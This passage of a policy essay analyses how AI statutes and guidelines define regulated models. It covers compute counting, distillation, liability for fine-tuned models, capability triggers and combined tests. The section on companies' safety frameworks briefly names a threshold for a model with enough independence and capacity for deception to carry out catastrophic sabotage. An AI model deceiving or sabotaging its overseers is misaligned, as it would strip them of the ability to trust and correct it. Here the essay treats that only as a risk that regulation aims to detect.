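The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason applies to data a developer finds online, but not to data it generated and then published. Drafters could limit the exemption to data that others generated.

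Industry wanted the compute used to generate synthetic data excluded from the count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register on the draft guidelines, argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The rule on discarded samples largely answers this, since a developer needs a record of what it generated and doesn't have to trace which samples it kept. The rule helps less when one dataset is used for several models. The developer could then count all the compute towards each model or divide it between them, and the guidelines do not specify which.

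### A total that depends on every part

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1×10^25 on generating private synthetic data. The total is 1.05×10^26, just above the American threshold. Leaving out the synthetic data lowers it to 9.5×10^25, and leaving out the reinforcement learning instead lowers it to 9×10^25, so the model crosses the threshold only if all three count.

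| Text | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | Unclear | Between 8×10^25 and 1.05×10^26 |
| SB 1047 | Probably left out | Not mentioned | 8×10^25 on the narrowest reading |
| SB 53 | Counts | Not mentioned | 9.5×10^25, unless a court adds the synthetic data |
| European Commission's method | Counts | Counts | 1.05×10^26 |

(Pre-training alone would put this model far above the EU's own threshold. The last row applies the Commission's method to the American figure.)

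Whether discarded samples count can also decide the outcome. If the developer kept one sample in ten and counted only those, the synthetic data would contribute 10^24 operations and the total would be 9.6×10^25.

No method of counting can settle a case this close with much confidence. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, a range of about 7.4×10^25 to 1.4×10^26 for this model. The definition in SB 53 contains no margin. A full count is more useful when the stages a narrower count would omit are large, for example when a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

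### Fine-tuning above 15 per cent

Counting all the compute would also mean counting a great deal of trivial work. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining labelled as fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or over several combined.

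They derive the figure from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, in which they take a model's error to be proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They put the random variation in measured error at about 1 per cent, so a drop of 2 per cent is enough to be confident of a real improvement. The compute needed for that drop is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

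The result depends heavily on the exponent. With OpenAI's value of about −0.05, the same calculation gives an increase of 50 per cent. The calculation also describes more of the same general training, whereas developers choose fine-tuning data to teach particular skills. The paper itself reports that three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, scored better on tests after fine-tuning that took less than 10 per cent of their training compute. A footnote cites UL2R, a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of training compute.

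The 15 per cent rule is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made a model more dangerous, but it does little harm as a way to reduce paperwork. The largest model it can exempt has a base just under 10^26 and just under 15 per cent added, for a total just under 1.15×10^26. The Commission's margin of error is twice that 15 per cent. SB 53 has no such exemption, although a developer might argue that "other material modifications" implies that immaterial fine-tuning does not count.

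### Reusing and expanding models

The next two adjustments deal with developers who start from an existing model. Cumulative counting includes the operations already used to build that model, but Pistillo and Villalobos argue that reuse also makes each new operation more effective.

By one estimate, distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning can reduce the compute needed by up to ten times. In kickstarting, a new model learns a task from demonstrations by trained models and may go on to surpass them. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier trained model to speed up the training of its successor.

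The tenfold figure summarises mixed results. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while DistilBERT was only 40 per cent smaller than its own. MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher. In another experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, or 2.5 times less. In a 2018 kickstarting experiment, an agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 when matching the earlier model and 2 to 5 when surpassing it.

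Some of these figures compare model sizes and others compare compute. Pistillo and Villalobos infer "ten times less compute" from "ten times smaller", but compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters, so the inference holds only if student and teacher train on the same number of tokens. A size ratio also doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the student kept.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The estimated saving is 20 to 76 per cent. The 76 per cent figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model, and the best result for a language model in the same study was 59.9 per cent. Most of the language experiments used BERT-Base or early GPT models. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, compared with roughly 400 billion for Llama 3.1 405B,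 and the experiments don't show that the saving holds at that scale.

Both adjustments would lower the threshold. For reused models, the American threshold would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 and the European one from 10^25 to 10^24. For expanded models, the American threshold would be 5×10^25, or 2×10^25 on the most cautious assumption. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations, so the burden on regulators looked manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the burden might not stay manageable, since distillation takes few resources (a team of six made Orca).

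They acknowledge that the numbers are weak, because they took them from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Later commentary treats the problem as real but does not improve the estimates. The Center for Data Innovation adds pruning (removing parts of a network) and quantization (storing its parameters less precisely) to the ways of inheriting a large model's behaviour "at a fraction of its cost", but does not say what fraction. Until somebody measures the savings on current models, a statute that fixed them at ten times or 76 per cent would be more precise than the evidence supports.

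An early draft of SB 1047 used expected performance instead of a fixed discount. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have allowed for compute savings of any size, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before they knew whether the law applied to them.

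### Inference

The last adjustment is for inference compute, which a model uses to answer requests after training. A developer can get the performance of a larger model by having a model produce many answers and keeping the best one, or by having it reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total.

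The paper's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations and expected to use about 10^11 per request. If its developer uses 10^15 per request instead, the paper multiplies the training figure by 100 to get 10^26. It describes the increase in operations per request as three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, but going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude.

A more serious problem is that the baseline of 10^11 operations covers only a single token from a model with 50 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 operations, a thousand times the baseline. A rule built on this baseline would multiply a model's training compute even when the model was doing nothing unusual.

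Even with a better baseline, inference compute is a poor fit for a threshold that developers must apply before training. The amount varies with each request, and if the weights are public, whoever runs the model decides it. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would find it economical to avoid a threshold by shifting compute from training to inference, because every answer becomes more expensive. They also expect regulators to struggle with mathematics and coding, where this trade-off could mean covering models trained with as little as 10^22 operations. Inference has become more important since they wrote, so lawmakers have a reason to regulate it, but it is still not part of a training total.

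### New York's distillation clause and the charge of double counting

Pistillo and Villalobos's second proposal for distillation is that the law cover a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, which requires no estimate of the compute saved. The distillation clause in the New York State Senate's original RAISE Act took almost the same approach, but set a floor of $5 million on the student's compute cost.

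The $5 million floor limited which models the clause covered. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the Act's other figures implied, $5 million buys 5×10^24 operations. A student model made with a tenth of the threshold compute would have cost $10 million and fallen under the Act, but one made with a fiftieth, the saving reported for MiniMA, would have cost $2 million and fallen outside it.

The New York State Senate's definition of distillation had narrower gaps. It described a "supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The word "supervised" might have excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher model only scored the student's attempts, and "smaller" might have excluded a student as large as its teacher. Somebody would also have had to test whether the two models had similar capabilities, and a compute threshold was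 supposed to make such testing unnecessary. Drafters could cover more cases by referring to any training that relies substantially on a larger model's outputs or judgements, and by dropping the requirement of similar capabilities.

The March 2026 amendment removed the clause before the Act took effect, so nobody learned how it would work. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide to the amendment, presents the removal as part of the alignment with California.

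The EU has no equivalent. When a student model is trained on private data generated by a teacher model, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the teacher. For example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6×10^25 operations to train needs about 8×10^23 more to write a trillion tokens. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes about 1.8×10^23. The Commission's total for the student is therefore about 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 3.7×10^25.

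The usual objection to including a teacher model's compute is double counting. If one teacher produces five students, its 3.6×10^25 operations appear in five totals, although the developer ran them only once. That would be a fair objection to a tax on compute, but a threshold is meant to judge what each model can do, and all five students benefited from the same teacher. The Commission already accepts double counting when weights are reused, since every model built on an existing one inherits its full training compute. It could defend treating distillation differently by arguing that copied weights carry over everything the original learned, while outputs pass on only part of it. That would justify counting less of the teacher's compute, but counting none of it seems too generous.

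*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) argues that California may need to count the teacher's compute when a model is distilled, because a developer could otherwise bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller student. This overstates the gap a little. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, even if they never release the model, and a large developer must still publish a safety framework and report on the risks of using the model internally. But the statute doesn't require a transparency report when the student is released, because the student isn't legally a frontier model.

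The gap is wider when teacher and student belong to different companies, since the student's developer may never have trained a large model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A clause like New York's would in principle cover such students if people in the state could use them. But the student's developer might not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and would have little reason to admit which teacher it used.

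### Who answers for the sum

The same difficulty arises when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The compute used for the original training and the later changes can be added together, but somebody has to be legally responsible for the total. The original developer didn't make the changes, and the company that did may have contributed almost none of the compute.

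Curl reads SB 53 as counting a base model's compute towards the total of a developer that later modifies it. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service and the base model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, it might become a frontier developer with all the duties of a large AI company. It might not be able to tell whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. Yet if the base model's compute does not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build products on other firms' models, could deploy systems close to the frontier with little oversight.

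The statute's wording supports both readings. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Airbnb itself would not have used close to 10^26 operations. But the next subdivision counts the original training run without saying who must have carried it out. New York and Illinois copied the definition without adding the one sentence that would settle the question.

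Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes legally responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6×10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2×10^25, equivalent to training a 400-billion-parameter model on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations would take 2.4×10^20 operations, 50,000 times less. The Commission uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. SB 1047's fixed threshold would have been 30 per cent of the training compute of a 10^26-operation model, but only 6 per cent for a model trained with five times as much.

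The guidelines also set fallback thresholds for companies that cannot find out or estimate the base model's original compute. If the EU classes the base model as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. When the base model used more than 10^25, the first fallback is always stricter than a threshold based on the actual compute, which gives later developers a reason to ask for the true number. The *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* submission notes that providers have to disclose training compute to regulators but not to the companies that build on their models, so those companies may not get it.

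A company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. But if the base model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must assess and reduce that risk.

The rule leaves a gap just below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If a company modifies a model trained with 9×10^24 operations using another 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, but the modification is only 22 per cent of the original. The company is not a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer's total is still below the threshold. The draft guidelines had apparently covered this case by adding the two figures. Industry objected in its submission that a small company could push a model over the threshold with a trivial change, and that developers might skip minor safety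 improvements to stay below it. The final text has no such rule for modifications below a third, although the Commission can still designate a model individually. Several companies could each add 20 or 30 per cent in turn without any of them becoming a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos's phrase about counting fine-tuning "in the aggregate" would cover such a chain if drafters applied it across companies.

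Curl would avoid the Airbnb result differently, by counting all the compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and leave out Airbnb, but it is less clear whether it would cover a firm like Cursor, and lawyers would dispute the meaning of "substantial". The one-third rule is easier to apply in advance and better at avoiding over-reach, since a company that adds a fraction of a per cent of the compute is plainly outside it. However, the rule would miss small modifications with large effects, such as fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards.

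SB 1047's idea of a derivative could cover that case if drafters removed the $10 million condition. The original developer would be responsible for small changes it could foresee, and a later developer would become responsible once its own contribution passed a third. The Commission's reasoning supports this approach. It holds developers who make large modifications responsible because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen them. The arrangement would be hardest to enforce for a model like Qwen, whose original developer is abroad and has not disclosed its compute.

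## The case for triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger sets the legal threshold by what a model can do when tested. Testers can look directly for what each item in a cumulative count stands in for. Supporters argue that if legislators want to stop AI from helping amateurs build biological weapons, the law should cover the models able to give that help. The harm to victims is the same whether the developer produced that ability with an enormous training run, unusually good data or distillation of someone else's model.

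A trigger based on what a model can do would remove much of the need to count compute. Developers would gain nothing by moving compute from one stage of training to another. Whether a distilled student model is covered would depend on whether it kept its teacher's dangerous ability, so nobody would have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to add. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the resulting model would still be covered.

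Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is the best-known statement of this view. Newsom (2024) said a key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's "actual risks". He thought a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people use a system, for example in critical decisions, which a test of the model alone cannot determine. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute and contains no capability trigger.

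The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. It also wants the definition to cover few models. These aims conflict once a dangerous ability becomes common. If 200 models can help someone build a weapon, a definition based on that ability covers all 200. Drafters have to choose between covering every dangerous model and covering only the few at the frontier, and their choice affects every wording below.

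### Equivalence to a reference model

A law that already counts compute can also cover any model as good as the ones its threshold would catch. The draft of SB 1047 that judged models by expected performance, dated 16 May 2024, took this form. In the wording that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, it covered models trained with enough computing power that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a 2024 model above 10^26 operations. The comparison was to rest on the usual benchmarks for leading models. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

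Specifying the year was clever because, as methods improved after 2024, matching a 2024 model would take less compute. The effective compute threshold would therefore fall without officials having to revise it.

At the end of 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare a forecast of its own model's performance with a guess about a hypothetical reference model. Drafters could avoid this by naming a real model and recording its scores on a fixed set of tests.

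The May wording also left a loophole for distilled models, because it tied expected performance to the "quantity of computing power". The developer of a distilled model could argue that nobody would expect much from so little compute, and that the ability came from the model it was distilled from. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an earlier version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly, which would have included the distilled model.

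Under either version, the developer made the judgement. The definition set no required level of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and its only safety margin was the word "similar". It did cover models that a company kept for its own use, because coverage depended on training, not release.

According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared the clause would eventually catch smaller models of similar general capability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. They were right that its reach would grow, because ordinary developers can meet a fixed 2024 standard within a few years. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost floor. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this a severe weakening and blamed industry lobbying. The amendment protected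 small developers but left out any cheap model that matched an expensive one.

### A score

Drafters can drop the reference model and write the required performance into the law as a number. The law might cover any model that solves more than half the tasks in a named test, or that scores above a set level on an index combining many tests. None of the three state laws does this. A proposed California ballot initiative comes closer, but would have a regulator set the number. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would set a capability threshold, certify independent evaluators and decide each year which companies to regulate. A company would also have to meet size thresholds based on measures such as its valuation or spending.

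A score looks as definite as a compute figure, but it depends on how the tester went about the test. Suppose a model finds a particular software flaw on 5 per cent of its attempts. Over 50 attempts, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent.

If the law sets a threshold score but not the number of attempts, the same model can score far below the threshold or far above it, depending on how many it gets. The tools, the prompts and any extra fine-tuning before the test also affect the score, so the law or the regulator has to specify those too.

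Chance also affects test scores. On a test of 200 independent tasks, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. To catch such a model 95 times in 100, a regulator would have to set the legal threshold at about 44 per cent instead of 50. That margin covers only luck in the choice of tasks, and weak elicitation would require a wider one.

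### A named dangerous ability

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities they worry about. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four capability thresholds:

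- significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as science undergraduates, in making chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage
- the ability to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon of this kind
- enough independence, access and capacity for deception that the model could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later
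- the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams

A model crosses the last threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in the same time.

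Anthropic's own experts assess the models, and its chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The company promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but does not specify how much elicitation it will do. The policy can also cover models used only inside the company. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination.

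OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds, though not for the same list of abilities. Anthropic's table has no entry for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a threshold that a model meets if it can automate finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one for help with high-impact cyberattacks.

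Companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. According to GovAI, the first committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, arguing that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. Legislators who put such thresholds into a statute would take away companies' freedom to rewrite them, and would also fix in law wording that Anthropic has repeatedly needed to revise.

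### Precursor traits

Some abilities are so dangerous that rules need to apply before a model has them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most cognitive work or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Because confirming the second kind of ability by experiment would be too dangerous, the bill also bans systems with traits that might appear before it.

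According to Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six examples. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for internal use. One example is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

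The list provides a safety margin by moving the ban to an earlier stage. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, also addresses elicitation by defining superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities. A developer therefore could not escape the ban by leaving out the last round of fine-tuning. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

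The margin may be so wide that the list no longer separates future systems from present ones. When announcing the bill, its sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Sponsors who also want a pause may not mind, but they could get one without a list of traits.

The wording on research is especially loose. "Automate" doesn't specify how much research must be automated, so it could cover a program that tunes one training setting overnight. "Greatly accelerate" implies a large increase, but a court would have to decide how large. In November the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. A doubling might well count as "greatly". It is less clear whether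 it would also meet Anthropic's own threshold, which compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That target would be narrower, but the September bill uses the term once and never defines it. The sponsors resorted to a compute threshold for the pause, which would start immediately. According to Stan, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

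### One ability under each wording

Finding flaws in software is a useful test of these wordings, because attackers and the programmers who repair the flaws need the same skill. The test uses three hypothetical models. A small specialist, trained with 10^24 operations, finds and exploits flaws expertly but does little else well. An efficient generalist, trained with 5×10^25, matches the assumed 2024 reference model on general benchmarks and is also expert at attacking software. A large model, trained with 2×10^26 operations on very little code, is very bad at attacking software.

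| Wording | Small specialist | Efficient generalist | Large model, weak at code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Equivalence on general benchmarks | Missed | Covered | Covered if its general performance is as expected |
| Score on a general index | Probably missed | Covered if the line is low enough | Depends on its other scores |
| Score on a test of finding flaws | Covered | Covered | Missed |
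| Named ability to find and exploit flaws | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Hacking as a precursor trait | Banned | Banned | Allowed, unless it has another listed trait |

A compute threshold misses the small, specialized models that Newsom warned about. An equivalence clause based on general performance misses them too. To cover them, drafters have to name the specific ability or choose a test that measures it.

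Drafters also have to decide how much of an attack a model must be able to carry out before the law covers it. A model that can find software flaws but cannot exploit them might fall outside both OpenAI's threshold and a ban on hacking, even though an experienced attacker could use its findings to break in. If finding flaws is enough to trigger the law, the law also covers tools that programmers use to repair their own code. That is tolerable when the law requires testing and controlled access, but a ban on possession would take those tools away from programmers too.

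### Knowing before training

Lawyers' first complaint about capability triggers is that a developer cannot know before training whether the law will apply. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can know this in advance. Anthropic, which has worked with such thresholds for three years, admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

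How much this matters depends on the penalty. If coverage brings only a duty to report, a developer surprised by its own model can file the report late in the project and lose little. The Sanders and Casar bill allows up to 20 years in prison, and Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People need to be able to tell what a criminal law forbids before they do it, but a developer could possess a banned system as soon as training finished, before anyone had tested it.

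Supporters of capability triggers can answer that developers train smaller versions of a model first and extrapolate from the results. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's error on text from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. A law could therefore use SB 1047's test of what a developer could "reasonably" expect.

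Forecasts are less reliable for individual abilities. The same report describes a task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Drafters could allow for this by protecting a developer whose honest forecast was wrong, provided it stopped, tested the model and told the regulator as soon as the ability appeared. That would be fair to developers, but it would provide less certainty than a count of operations.

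### Testing before it is too late

A trigger that depends on the finished model may come too late, because by then a thief can copy the weights and employees may already be using the model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give a federal programme the weights, training data and architecture before deployment, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. If "deployment" means release to customers, developers could use a model internally for months before they had to submit anything.

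Developers can test earlier, because they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). It also aimed for tests that would give warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. Because this sixfold margin is wider than the fourfold gap between tests, at least one tested checkpoint always falls inside it. Suppose a developer has tested a model at 10^24 operations and is training it up to 10^26, with the next checkpoints at 4×10^24, 1.6×10^25 and 6.4×10^25. If a dangerous ability would appear at 6×10^25, tests for the full ability would find it at 6.4×10^25, just too late. A warning test set six times lower, at 10^25, would go off at the 1.6×10^25 checkpoint.

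The arithmetic assumes that each test shows what the checkpoint can do. A half-trained model has not had its final fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the tester has to do a quick version of both. Users may also find better prompts and tools after release. These difficulties may help explain why Anthropic's margins have become less exact. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lower safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. A regulator can question such an argument, but could much more easily show that a developer had missed a fourfold checkpoint.

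Under the California initiative, companies would have to notify the commission of a proposed expansion in capability, and the commission could delay it in limited circumstances. This would give the commission time, but someone would still have to forecast the expansion.

### Who runs the test

If a low score keeps a model outside the law, its developer has an obvious reason not to test it too hard. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by allowing few attempts, supplying poor tools and skipping fine-tuning. The naval powers declared the weight of their own ships without inspectors, and several cheated. A weak test would be harder to call cheating, because no one knows how much effort is enough.

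Outside testers are the natural remedy, provided they get enough access. Biometric Update reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations. Testers with the model's weights could do their own fine-tuning. Anthropic's external review is more limited. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but their main job is to assess a report the company has written. Anthropic's policy requires a review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of that governance, can request a review at other times, but the result may stay private.

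A statute could go further and treat a model as having an ability if an approved tester can bring it out within a stated budget, for example two weeks of work with access to the weights and $50,000 of computing. A developer would then no longer benefit from running a weak test. The figures would be arbitrary and would need updating, but a developer could run the same test in advance and get a rough idea of whether its model would be covered.

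No agency could do this for every model. Under a rule based only on ability, the maker of every modified Llama model on Hugging Face would have to test it or guess whether the rule applied. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill limits its programme to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the California initiative starts with companies of a certain size.

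## The case for combining compute and capability tests

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses compute to decide which models the government will test. Many researchers recommend this order because compute thresholds and capability tests each make up for a weakness in the other. A regulator can measure compute early and with little effort, then spend its limited testing budget on the few models above the threshold.

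### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for this approach. They treat compute as an indirect measure of the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous. Because these relationships don't always hold, they would attach only light or reversible duties to compute and base the burdensome ones on a more direct measure of risk. A developer that crossed the threshold would notify the government, test its model and, without waiting for the results, protect the weights from theft. The test results would determine which further safeguards it needed, and the developer of a harmless model could drop the early precautions.

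Heim and Koessler also rate possible measures against the features a regulator would want. Four of their eleven measures are shown here.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Ease of outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
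| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they explain why the two researchers call the debate over compute versus capability "misguided". Other regulators already screen this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the fuller analysis only if it does.

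Unlike supporters of cumulative counting, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and that recounting after every modification would be impractical. They accept that later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they would measure these gains in the capability tests, perhaps with the compute threshold set about ten times lower as a safety margin. Their point about fine-tuning is weaker now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If counting only pre-training left a model below the threshold, the model would never undergo the tests meant to measure the later gains.

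Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report advises against using compute alone to set thresholds and suggests that it may work best as an initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. It also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, citing "widespread null compliance" with an earlier AI policy in New York.

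Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which uses only compute to determine whether a model is a frontier model. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a compute-only test is defensible as long as the duties are mostly to publish and report, but it would be hard to defend in a licensing law.

### "Any of" and "all of"

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and co-authors, describes two ways to add capability tests to a compute threshold. A law can require tests for models above the threshold, or it can use test results to cover models below it. The choice depends on whether drafters want to cover models that meet any of the conditions or only those that meet all of them.

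Suppose a compute threshold misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and a capability test misses 30 per cent. If the errors are independent, an "any of" rule misses only the models that escape both:

0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent.

An "all of" rule misses every model that escapes either one:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 per cent.

For harmless models, an "all of" rule does better. If the compute threshold wrongly covers 10 per cent of them and the test wrongly covers 5 per cent, an "any of" rule covers 14.5 per cent and an "all of" rule covers 0.5 per cent. In practice the errors would overlap, since a small dangerous model is likely both to fall below the compute threshold and to go untested. An "any of" rule would then miss more than 6 per cent of dangerous models, though never more than the better of its two conditions would miss alone.

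The difference is larger when developers deliberately try to evade the rule. A developer can escape an "all of" rule by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail, but to escape an "any of" rule it has to stay below every threshold. An exemption is harder to exploit when it requires every condition, which is why the 1930 naval treaty exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they met all four of its conditions.

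The $100 million cost floor in SB 1047 shows how an added condition can exempt models that exceed a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming optimistic chip rental prices. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach the floor. They also cite research finding that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the effective threshold would rise to about 2.9×10^26 in a little over two years without any official changing it.

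### How the EU combines them

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions" (July 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). One condition is that the model has "high impact capabilities", and the other is that the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

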